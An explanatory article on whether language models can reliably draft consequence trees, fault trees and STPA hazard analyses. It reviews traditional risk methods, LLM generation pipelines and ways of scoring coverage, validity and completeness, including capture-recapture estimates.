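# Can language models generate reliable consequence trees for risk assessment?

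## What a consequence tree is and what would make one reliable

A consequence tree is a branching diagram of what could follow, step by step, from one starting event, such as a broken pump, a power cut or the release of a new technology. Each branch is a possible next step, and a path runs from the starting event to a final outcome. Engineers draw these trees to see how a small fault can grow into an accident. Foresight groups and policy advisers use them to think through the effects of a trend or a decision. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now draft one in minutes. Whether anyone should rely on the draft depends on what makes a tree good, which risk analysts were debating long before chatbots existed.

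Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The analyst answers with a list. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and a measure of the damage x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same value. Paté-Cornell (2025) still draws on their definition for quantitative work. A consequence tree is a way to generate the list, since each path is one scenario. A tree without numbers shows what can go wrong and how it ends, but not how likely each scenario is.

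### Trees, and the lists behind them

An event tree works forward from an initiating event, such as a loss of cooling. At each later point, the analyst considers whether the next safeguard works or fails, until every path has reached an end. For a nuclear plant, the end is either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Event tree*.

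A fault tree works backward from a failure, the "top event", through its possible causes to basic events that need no further explanation. Causes are joined by AND gates, which need all of them, or OR gates, which need at least one. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from an oil and gas pipeline, where corrosion requires water AND an acid medium, and the acid medium can be hydrogen sulfide OR oxygen OR carbon dioxide. The example has three "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event. Fault trees date from the early 1960s, and US nuclear and aviation regulators require them. In reactor work, the event tree supplies the fault tree's top event, which analysts then break down until they reach parts and actions with known failure rates (NRC, *Fault tree*).

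The Futures Wheel, which Jerome Glenn invented in 1971 as a student, also produces a tree, but by a much simpler method. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes how a group writes a trend or event in the middle of a sheet, adds a ring of direct consequences, and then asks "what happens next?" about each one to get the second ring, repeating the question for further rings. The finished wheel usually has no probabilities, and Glenn concedes that it can make it unclear when consequences would occur and which are more likely.

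Other risk assessment methods produce lists. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for hazards (conditions or events that could lead to harm) by applying guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to each part of a process. For example, "no flow" in a cooling pipe becomes one row in a table, with its consequences and existing controls. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table of how each part can fail and what the failure does, with scores for severity, occurrence and detection.

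In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts look for unsafe control actions rather than broken parts. Thomas (2019) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who or what controls the system, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead from those actions to a loss. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, is given when it does harm, comes too early, too late or out of order, or stops too soon. The scenarios from the last step resemble paths, but the main product is still a list.

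Analysts build trees from such lists, so an event missing from the list gets no tree. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a guide for reactor designers, places the search for initiating events before the event trees and includes HAZOP and FMEA among the suggested search techniques.

### A small event tree with invented numbers

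Every number in this example is invented. A chemical reactor loses its cooling 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm should then sound, but it fails with probability 0.01. The operator should hear it and shut the reactor down, but misses a working alarm with probability 0.1. If nobody shuts the reactor down, the pressure rises and a relief valve should open. If the valve fails, which happens with probability 0.01, the vessel ruptures.

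The alarm, the operator and the valve each have two possible outcomes, which gives eight combinations. Most real trees need pruning at this point, which *A Formally Verified HOL4 Algebra for Event Trees* (Abdelghany, Ahmad and Tahar, 2020) calls reduction. In this example, the operator cannot respond to a silent alarm, and the valve does not matter once the reactor is off, so five paths remain.

| Alarm | Operator | Relief valve | Outcome | Calculation | Times a year |
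|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | Responds | Not needed | Safe shutdown | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.9 | 0.0891 |
| Sounds | Misses it | Opens | Pressure released | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.009801 |
| Sounds | Misses it | Fails | Rupture | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.000099 |
| Silent | No response | Opens | Pressure released | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Silent | No response | Fails | Rupture | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

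The frequency of a single path is the frequency of the starting event multiplied by the probability of each branch, given everything that has already happened on that path. The operator's 0.1, for instance, applies only when the alarm has sounded. The valve's 0.01 has to hold on both rupture paths, and it would not if one power cut had silenced the alarm and disabled the valve. *HRA Event Tree*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), adds that the probabilities leaving any branch point must sum to 1, which is a useful check.

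An incident can follow only one path, so the frequencies of different paths can be added. The two paths that end in rupture have frequencies of 9.9 and 1.0 in 100,000 a year, which add up to about 11 in 100,000 a year, or one rupture in roughly 9,200 years of operation.

A fault tree for the same rupture would combine the loss of cooling AND the valve failure AND either a silent alarm OR an inattentive operator. Its two minimal cut sets match the two rupture paths in the table.

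About nine-tenths of the risk comes from cases where the alarm works but the operator misses it. If the analyst hadn't thought of that possibility, the estimate would be 1.0 in 100,000 a year, about eleven times too low, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

### Six criteria

The missing operator is a failure of *coverage*, the share of relevant hazards or consequences that an analysis contains. In practice, researchers measure coverage against a reference list of hazards or scenarios, usually from experts.

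A branch in the tree is *valid* if, for the system in question, the cause can occur and the effect follows. A relief valve that freezes shut may be a valid branch for an outdoor plant in Alberta but not for a plant in Singapore.

*Plausibility* is how believable raters find a branch, and it is a poor guide to validity. In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca of the French utility EDF asked Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system with three components, two of which must work. Such a system fails when any two components fail, so the tree needs three pairs. Copilot returned a well-formatted tree with only two. Reworded requests gave other wrong trees, including one with four components. A footnote added later reports that newer models got every example right at the first attempt. The case therefore no longer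 shows how capable models are, but it still shows that a tree can look right and omit a way the system can fail.

People have the same trouble without software. Some Futures Wheel groups enter a consequence only if everyone present finds it plausible, a practice its advocate Peter Wagschal named the "rule of unanimity". The rule keeps out wild speculation, but it can do little to stop a group from mistaking correlations for causes, an error Glenn warns of, because everyone in the group can make the same mistake.

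*Novelty* means that a branch is absent from the reference list or unfamiliar to the raters. It is hard to count as a merit, since the experts may have overlooked the branch or left it out because it cannot happen. Only checking the branch's validity can show which.

*Repeatability* is how consistently repeated runs, or different models, produce the same tree from the same input. Low repeatability suggests that any single tree is partly due to chance. High repeatability doesn't show that the trees are correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time, such as omitting the operator.

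*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the branches given a 10% probability should come true. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished probability, a measure of a state of knowledge, from frequency, a count of outcomes, but used frequency to set the probability scale. Whether the subject is a horse race or a reactor, a probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person should have of drawing 632 or lower, blindfolded, from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

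These estimates are hard to check because the events of most interest are rare. A rupture expected once in 9,200 years gives an analyst almost no data to compare with the estimate. Sometimes, though, events do allow a comparison. Leveson and Thomas (2018) report in the *STPA Handbook* that a manufacturer of aircraft batteries expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

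Coverage and validity probably matter most for risk assessment. Invalid branches take reviewers time to reject, a great deal of it if there are hundreds, but missing branches are harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to question.

### Why there is no complete answer key

Coverage is hard to score because nobody has a full list of what can happen. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents from 1975, raised this problem for risk analysis in general. They argued that any list of scenarios is finite while the possibilities are infinite, and they worried about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but answered that the objection applies equally to every alternative to a reactor. They proposed adding a category called "other" for all the scenarios not yet imagined. An analyst can estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem,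 the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, using the fact that nothing in that category has happened so far. The category makes the list logically complete, but it doesn't identify any of the missing scenarios.

People discover some of those scenarios only when they happen. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. A reference list written before the incident probably would not have included that path, so a model that proposed it would not have improved its coverage score. Clifford Beck of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wrote in 1959 that it is "never entirely assured that all potential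 accidents have been examined", and the NRC still quotes him in its 2026 guide.

Context also changes how bad a given branch is. In Kaplan and Garrick's illustration, the ocean is a hazard to everyone, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but endanger it in the air, so designers had software block them until it detected signs of landing, including weight on the wheels and wheel spin. On one very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, the reversers stayed locked, and the aircraft ran off the end into a small hill. Leveson and Thomas use the accident to show how a loss can occur when no component has failed. It also shows that "the reversers stay locked" can be the safe outcome in flight but lead to a crash on landing, so a reference list made for flight would be wrong for landing.

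Competent experts draw different trees, partly because they divide scenarios more or less finely. Kaplan and Garrick point out that a scenario such as "pipe break" is really a category that covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, so one team may give it a single branch where another gives it four. Experts also differ in what they know. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational observers with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk, but real experts seldom have identical evidence. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who saw no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it.

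The choice of method also matters. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that fault trees, event trees, HAZOP and a variant of FMEA found, and many more, often involving software. They are promoting their own method and may overstate its advantage, but FMEA does concentrate on single equipment failures, so a team that uses it alone will tend to miss accidents in which every part worked.

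Nuclear regulators have built their procedures around such differences. In the late 1940s, Edward Teller's reactor safeguards committee asked each reactor's planner to imagine the worst possible accident, then tried to think of a worse one. If the committee succeeded, the analysis was inadequate. The NRC now recommends a team of at least three people, a combination of methods for new designs, and an independent review. It also recommends starting with a "blank sheet of paper" and comparing the result with older lists at the end, because people who start from an existing list tend to debate which entries apply and forget to look for what is missing. A reference list in a study of language models is therefore one group's work, by one method, at one date. It is useful to know whether a model's output matches that list, but a match does not show that the output is correct.

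### How a language model produces a tree

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, so sequences that are common in that writing become likely in the output. To produce an answer, a program usually draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs on the same request can therefore differ at an early word and produce different branches. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2; close to zero, the program takes the top candidate practically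 every time. Developers also have people compare answers, then train the model further to make the kind they prefer more likely. This makes models much more useful, though it can also favor answers that sound familiar or agree with the user. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they generate that reasoning token by token as well. Prediction alone does not check a branch against the actual plant, so the model needs drawings, incident records or a simulator to consult, or an engineer has to do the checking.

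## How to produce a tree with a language model

A user can ask a model for the whole tree in one request and accept the result, or put more effort into writing a program that splits the job into many small requests and checks each reply. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of language models in safety engineering, describes a shift from single prompts to procedures with several steps or several agents, along with growing use of technical documents as input.

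### One request for a list

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tried a method that anyone can copy. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, eight losses, eight hazards and a few examples of unsafe control actions, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions in one reply. A typical unsafe action was the autobrake controller giving the brake command during the takeoff roll. Annotators who knew STPA judged 39 of the 50 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect.

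This is quick, and the earlier items are in the model's context as it writes, which should reduce repeats. But the result is a list with no branches, and the user has fixed its length in advance. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, four for each, and 320 scenarios that lead to a loss. A list of 50 can't include them all, and the reply doesn't show which ones are missing.

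Irrelevant input also leads to irrelevant output. The eight hazards came from several worked examples in the *STPA Handbook*, so the prompt included hazards for a satellite and a nuclear plant as well as the aircraft. When the team asked for 50 loss scenarios in the same way, 22 concerned hazards from the other examples, such as a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The annotators marked 49 of the 50 scenarios correct and useful, including all 22 of these, so the 98% score is a poor measure of how useful the output is for analyzing wheel brakes.

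### Expansion round by round

A program can build a tree by asking a language model for the consequences of the starting event, then for the consequences of each answer, and so on. This is the Futures Wheel question, repeated. The method needs only a starting event and a short description, but its main problem is the size of the tree.

If every node has b branches and the expansion runs for d rounds, the tree has bᵈ end points. The reactor example had two branches at each of three steps, hence its eight combinations before pruning. Open questions rarely have only two answers. With five branches per node, there are 125 end points after three rounds and 3,125 after five. With ten, there are 1,000 after three rounds and 100,000 after five. A reviewer has to read the intermediate branches too, which brings the total to

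b + b² + … + bᵈ = b(bᵈ − 1) / (b − 1)

or 3,905 branches for five rounds of five. At two minutes each, that is 130 hours of reading. Mistakes multiply at the same rate: in a three-round tree with five branches per node, one wrong branch in the first round has 25 of the 125 end points beneath it.

A person or a rule therefore has to prune the tree. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that forecasts what could follow if people acted on a chatbot's advice. The program builds the tree level by level, and each request to the model includes the whole chain of events so far. The model describes each new event and labels its likelihood (low, medium or high), timing (days, months or years) and severity. Expansion stops at a set depth, or earlier if every event on the latest level has a low likelihood. The program then ranks the events by likelihood and severity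 and keeps only the top few. An event can have several parents, so branches that lead to the same event can share it.

Pruning during the expansion saves more. If the program keeps at most ten events per round and requests five consequences of each, five rounds produce 180 branches instead of 3,905.

Relying on the labels is risky because they come from the same model as the branches. A rule that dropped every "low" branch would delete the failed relief valve from the reactor example, since its probability is 0.01, along with the rupture that follows. Ranking by severity as well helps, but an early step can look harmless and still lead to a disaster three steps later. Sun and colleagues fed the forecasts back to the chatbot, and its revised answers won more comparisons than they lost against other methods on three safety benchmarks. Because they tested the answers, and a wrong forecast can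 still prompt a more careful answer, their results offer little evidence on whether the labels are reliable.

### Slots that the model must fill

STPA defines a fixed number of ways a control action can be unsafe, so ordinary code can list all the combinations and leave the model to fill them in. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this.

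The user supplies a short file with the system's name, a plain description and the candidate control actions. The model then freely writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure, which lists who or what controls the system and which actions each controller can take. For every action of every controller, the code then creates one empty slot for each type of unsafe action. An autobrake controller whose only action is "brake" gets four slots: no braking when it is needed, braking that does harm, braking at the wrong time, and braking that stops too soon or lasts too long.

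The model must fill each slot with a concrete unsafe action or explain why the slot doesn't apply. For every unsafe action, the code adds a slot for a safety constraint, a rule that would prevent the action. Other checks then flag problems such as vague wording ("adequate", "timely"), and the tool logs every call to the model for auditing.

This prevents the skipping that a single request allows. Tetteh and colleagues call it completeness by construction, but a full grid does not guarantee a full list of hazards, because the grid's rows come from a control structure that the model wrote. If the model leaves out the maintenance crew, who can disconnect the brakes, the grid can be full without covering anything the crew might do. On the same three systems (a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o averaged 45 slots per system and Anthropic's Claude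 Sonnet 4 averaged 183. At four slots per action, that is about 11 actions against 46. Both models' grids are complete in the tool's sense, but at least one model's grids must describe the systems poorly.

*ARGOS* (2026), which concerns robots that take spoken or written instructions, goes further and rejects enumerating hazards from a fixed list of functions. A list limited to "navigate" and "lift" doesn't cover a user's request to heat a sealed can. *ARGOS* instead derives hazards from the attributes of the objects and the situation. The objection to fixed lists is weaker for a pump or a brake, whose functions engineers know in advance.

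Slots raise another worry: a model may fill them because they are there. Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on a description of itself, with these results:

| Model | Slots | With a constraint | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 156 | 156 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 241 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 125 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 25 | 23 |

By design, a slot should lack a constraint only if the tool recorded it as "not applicable", which happens when the model chooses that or the code can't read its reply. Claude Opus 4.8 marked none of its 156 slots that way. That looks suspicious, because some actions in such a tool happen once and are over, and it is hard to see how sending a report, for example, can go on for too long. A fluent model can always come up with something, such as that the sending stopped after half the recipients, and only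 an engineer can judge whether that is an insight or padding. No practicing safety engineers have independently scored the tool's analyses.

GPT-4o mini left 23 slots blank, so not every model fills every slot it is given. The blanks aren't evidence of better judgment, since a weak model may also use "not applicable" to skip hard cases. A fair test would include some slots that cannot apply and count how often each model fills them anyway.

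### Fault trees and system documents

To produce a fault tree, the model needs a description of the system and a named top event, and it works backward from that event to its causes. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) set up a version of GPT-4 that lists the events and gates and writes the code to draw the tree. They ran it 15 to 20 times on each of four short system descriptions.

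GPT-4 had the most trouble with the gates. In an aircraft's cabin air supply, two air-conditioning packs must both work, so the loss of either one is a failure and the gate should be OR. GPT-4 kept choosing AND, apparently because the description contained the word "both". If each pack fails independently with probability 0.01 (an invented figure), an AND gate gives the air supply a failure probability of 0.0001, while the correct OR gate gives 0.0199, about 200 times as much. For a pair of gas sensors, GPT-4 chose OR when the gate should have been AND. It also missed the emergency brakes as a backup in the wheel-brake system, and gave no causes for a relay failure in a tank system, even when asked to expand it.

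Clegg and colleagues expected to make 5 to 10 corrections per analysis, and the errors could change from one run to the next. Most users in their group still preferred to start from the model's draft. But the prompt that finally improved the tank tree specified which two events to connect and which gate to use, so a person new to the system, who wouldn't already know the answer, could not have written it.

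The later footnote in the EDF study suggests that models newer than GPT-4 make fewer mistakes of this kind. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models for most of the drafting. Experts wrote fault trees for three scenarios, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the rest from a syntax definition and an expert example, and experts reviewed the drafts. This produced 126 trees averaging 140 nodes each. The benchmark measures how well models use a finished tree to diagnose a fault, so it gives no error rate for drafting.

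Its text format is still worth copying. Software can check the syntax, and when one failure feeds several branches, the file records it once and the branches refer to it. This keeps the tree small and exposes shared causes, such as a power cut that silences the alarm and disables the relief valve.

A nuclear safety system needs more than a short description. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026) builds its tree from the documentation of an emergency cooling system at Millstone Point Unit 1, a closed American reactor. The tree shows what has to work, with a goal at the top, followed by functions, subfunctions, components and the conditions each component needs to do its job. An engineer can follow it upward from a broken valve to see which functions fail.

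They used retrieval, in which a program searches the documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. It works as follows:

1. The team standardizes component names, spells out abbreviations and cuts the text into passages of up to 1,500 characters.
2. For each layer of the tree, the program searches for the ten passages closest in meaning to the layer's definition and the parent items already in the tree.
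3. GPT-4o proposes the next items and the gates that connect them, in a fixed format.
4. Code checks the format and the identifiers, and adds valid items to the master file, which supplies the parents for the next layer.

In all five runs, the top three layers matched the reference model exactly. In the lower layers, each run missed one to three components and two to six conditions, and 89% to 96% of the gates between subfunctions and components were correct. Requests that expanded one parent at a time averaged 90.4 on a 100-point score for agreement with the reference model, while requests that expanded batches of fifteen averaged 86.4. Scores varied by about two points between runs, so this difference is probably real, but the differences between neighboring batch sizes may not be.

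A model can draw on records of past incidents as well as manuals. *HARNESS* (2025), a system for high-risk US Department of Energy sites, takes a work plan, retrieves similar past events and reports hazards and controls missing from the plan. Retrieving manuals or incident records links branches to sources a reviewer can check. Retrieval can't supply undocumented modifications or accidents that haven't happened yet, and if the search ranks a crucial passage too low, the model never receives it.

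### Six agents and a Futures Wheel

New technologies have no manuals and few incident reports. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) started from short descriptions of four products: a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches service providers with people who want to end their lives.

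Six agents, each a separate instance of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, do the brainstorming. Each has a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In the first round, each agent lists immediate consequences of the product. In the second, it adds what could follow from those. In the third, it reviews the whole chain and describes a "systemic" consequence, one that affects markets or society at large, and its impact. Each agent sees only its own earlier answers, so one agent's early idea can't influence the others. The team tried a fourth round and found it redundant.

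The attitudes are there for balance. In a pilot without them, over 90% of the third-round results were risks. With them, the share fell to 37% for the toy and 53% for the griefbot. The share of risks in a tree depends a good deal on the cast's attitudes, so users shouldn't read it as a finding about the product.

Next, each agent sorts its own consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases. This step seems dependable. When three of the researchers sorted 75 consequences from one run by hand, they found 25 risks. The agents had labeled all 25 as risks, plus only two that the researchers found unclear. Finally, another OpenAI model, o4-mini, merges the six lists. It starts with the first agent's risks, then adds only new ones from each of the other lists in turn.

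The pipeline stays readable because it never grows a full tree. An average run for the toy produced 86 consequences, of which 32 were risks and 27 remained after the merger. The griefbot produced 110 consequences, of which 58 were risks and 47 remained, and the other two products fell in between. With six agents, these totals come to only 14 to 18 end points per agent, about what two and a half branches per node would give over three rounds.

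Fröhling and colleagues ran the whole process 30 times for each product. The total number of different risks and benefits rose until about the twentieth run and then leveled off, so a single run misses much of what the same agents can produce. The plateau is specific to this model and these prompts, and some risks may still be missing after 30 runs.

The merger is the weakest step. In one run it removed 2 of 27 risks, and the average similarity between the remaining risks hardly changed. The published list for the companion chatbot still has separate entries for a decline in mental health, a decline in physical and mental health, and a rise in mental health emergencies, all described as burdening healthcare. Tetteh and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared the output of different models. Their first version matched items by identifier, so it reported total disagreement whenever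 two models named the same controller differently. The current version counts shared words. Comparing by meaning instead raises the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points, though it may count too many items as matches.

The published lists also leave out most of the steps leading to each risk, giving only the risk and its impact. One entry for the companion chatbot describes cybersecurity threats multiplying and disrupting international digital commerce, and the reader has to guess how a chatbot for lonely people would cause that. Some expert reviewers rejected risks because they saw no plausible link to the product. A tree that kept the intermediate steps would at least let them see which step they disagreed with.

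The agents produced few technical risks and no environmental ones. Fröhling and colleagues suspect both the prompts and the training data. The prompts are a plausible cause, because their definition of "systemic" lists markets, health, safety, security, rights and society, but not the environment. Both experts who reviewed the toy's risks added electronic waste. The agents might have included it too if the prompt had contained a line about the environment.

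### Choosing a procedure

The choice of method depends largely on what the user already has. Open expansion needs only an idea for a product. Slots make sense once engineers can name the controllers and their actions, and retrieval is useful when the documents are too long for one prompt. A single request is fine for quickly checking a list that people have already written, since the consequences it misses do little harm there.

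When the tree is built from slots, it helps to have an engineer correct the control structure before the model fills them in, because each missing action removes four slots. Running two models on the control structure alone and comparing their lists of actions is an easy way to find omissions. If the lists differ as much as 11 actions and 46, the description probably needs work.

In open expansion, the user has to balance breadth against depth. Five branches over three rounds and eleven branches over two both produce about 120 end points. More branches make the tree more likely to include an unusual first step, while more rounds show how effects build on one another. However, longer paths are more likely to contain an error. If nine in ten branches are valid and errors are independent, 73% of three-step paths are valid throughout, but only 59% of five-step paths are. Adding branches is probably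 more useful than adding rounds unless the subject is a cascade, such as a failure that spreads through a power grid.

Small requests and repeated runs both add expense and time. Expanding one parent at a time is the safer default for a technical system, where a single wrong gate can change the result by a factor of hundreds. For brainstorming, the same budget may be better spent on extra runs if someone is prepared to remove the duplicates.

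Pruning is best delayed. A program can hide low-ranked branches from the main view but keep them in the file, along with the labels that lowered their rank. A reviewer can then search the hidden branches for severe outcomes, which takes far less time than reading the full tree and could recover the failed relief valve branch.

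## How to score coverage, novelty and plausibility

Evaluators usually score a tree by breaking it into items, such as hazards, single branches or whole paths, and comparing them with a reference list. In an invented example, experts list 40 hazards for a plant, a model lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists.

### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of the reference list that the model found, here 25 of 40, or 62.5%. It is the usual measure of coverage. Precision is the share of the model's items that match the reference list, here 25 of 50, or 50%. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are:

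F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the plant, F1 is 56%. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026), which tests models on sorting research papers, describes F1 as a balanced measure for cases where both kinds of error matter. In risk assessment, missing a hazard is usually the worse error. A model with 50% recall and 62.5% precision would also have an F1 of 56%, but it would miss five more of the experts' hazards. Evaluators should therefore report recall and precision separately.

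Recall also tends to rise with the length of the list. A model that lists 500 hazards will probably match more of the experts' 40 than a model that lists 50, so a fair comparison needs lists of similar length.

Precision has a different flaw: a hazard that the experts overlooked counts as an error. To correct this, engineers have to check the model's 25 unmatched items. Suppose they find that 15 are valid and 10 are not. The share of valid items is then 40 of 50, or 80%. Adding the 15 to the reference list brings it to 55 hazards, of which the experts found 40 and the model also found 40, so each has a recall of 73%. Before the check, the experts had a perfect score only because the list was theirs. (Their 40 items need checking too.)

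### When two items count as the same

All of these figures depend on the 25 matches, but two lists rarely describe a hazard in the same words. Tetteh and colleagues tried two matching rules on STPA analyses by different models. One rule removes common words such as "the", then divides the number of words two items share by the number of distinct words across both. A result above 0.4 counts as a match. The other rule uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small language model computes for each item so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers. The match rate is the number of matched pairs divided by the length of the longer list.

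| Type of item | Match rate by shared words | Match rate by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% |
| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% |
| Controllers | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22.2% | 75.2% |
| Safety constraints | 15.7% | 58.4% |

Controllers have short names, so the choice of matching rule hardly matters for them. For everything else, match rates under the two rules differ by 43 to 61 percentage points. At the rates for hazards, the plant's two lists would have about 10 matches under one rule and 35 under the other, so the model's recall would be 25% or 88% for the same lists. A published recall figure therefore means little unless the study also reports its matching rule.

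Tetteh and colleagues treat the higher rate as an upper bound, and both rules can accept a pair whose causes and effects differ. Ignoring "to", "relief valve fails to open" and "relief valve fails to close" share three of five distinct words. The word rule accepts this score of 0.6, although one fault can burst the vessel and the other lets its contents escape. It rejects "pressure relief device stuck closed" as a match for the first phrase because they share only one word of eight. "Corrosion causes leak" and "leak causes corrosion" get a perfect score. If the rule discards "and" and "or" as common words, it also can't detect the wrong gates that GPT-4 put in its fault trees. Embeddings handle synonyms better, but they may still match opposite faults in the same valve because the topic is similar. Validity therefore needs a separate check, and it can be low. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique,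 2026) cites a HAZOP evaluation in which only 19% to 37% of the scenarios from four leading models were valid.

Comparing items field by field would catch many of these errors. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) pairs each reference item with at most one model item by similarity, then scores each field of the pair separately. In a consequence tree, the fields could be the cause, the effect, the gate and the conditions under which the branch holds. Allowing each item only one match stops a vague entry such as "equipment failure" from matching ten hazards. It also penalizes a model that divides hazards less finely than the experts do, so the evaluator should set the level of detail beforehand.

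A language model can make the matching decisions too. In *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026), a model decides whether two database entries refer to the same thing, and experts review its answers. The audit also looks for pairs on which the model gave the same answer three times and the expert disagreed, because repeating the question won't expose such errors. Expert review was a sensible precaution because GPT-5 did both the extraction and the matching in the main experiments. For hazards, reviewers should sample rejected pairs as well as accepted ones.

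### Estimating what both lists miss

Two lists can also give an estimate of how many hazards are on neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 for fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and to Lincoln, who devised it again in 1930 for waterfowl. A biologist catches and tags n₁ animals, releases them, later catches n₂ and finds that m of those have tags. If the two catches are independent, the tagged share of the second catch, m/n₂, should be close to the share of the whole population N in the first catch, n₁/N. Rearranged, this gives

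N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If the experts list 40 hazards, the model lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 25 = 80 hazards. The two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different hazards, so about 15 are on neither list. Chapman's version of the estimate, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 79.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) applies the method to networks of causes and effects. Software engineers have long used it to estimate the number of defects, treating the defects that each inspector finds as a catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that Eick and colleagues introduced this use in a study of 13 review sessions for which nobody knew the true number of defects. The true number of hazards is also unknown, so the estimate is credible only if its assumptions hold.

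Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), a paper on counting cases of disease, notes that one way to ensure it is to make the second search a random sample of the whole population. A health agency can do this with patients, but the approach doesn't carry over to hazards, because nobody can randomly sample hazards that no one has thought of.

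Experts and models also learn from many of the same textbooks and accident reports. Suppose the plant has 120 hazards and the literature covers 80 of them. If the experts draw their 40 from those 80 and the model independently draws its 50 from the same 80, the expected overlap is 25 and the formula returns 80, the size of the literature. The two lists together contain 65 hazards, so the analysis looks 81% complete when it is 54% complete, and 55 hazards are missing rather than 15. The error is probably larger in practice, because both lists will favor well-known hazards. If that raises the overlap to 35, the estimate falls to 57 and only two hazards appear to be missing.

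Replacing the team with a second model is likely to make this worse. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models tended to list similar limitations of a given paper on microbes and cancer, while experts generally listed different, complementary ones.

Other errors push the estimate up. An invalid item adds to the model's list but can't match a valid hazard on the experts' list. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate is the true total divided by the other list's precision, so a list that is half wrong doubles the estimate. Removing the model's 10 invalid hazards lowers the plant's estimate from 80 to 64. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If only 10 of the 25 matches were found, the original estimate would rise from 80 to 200.

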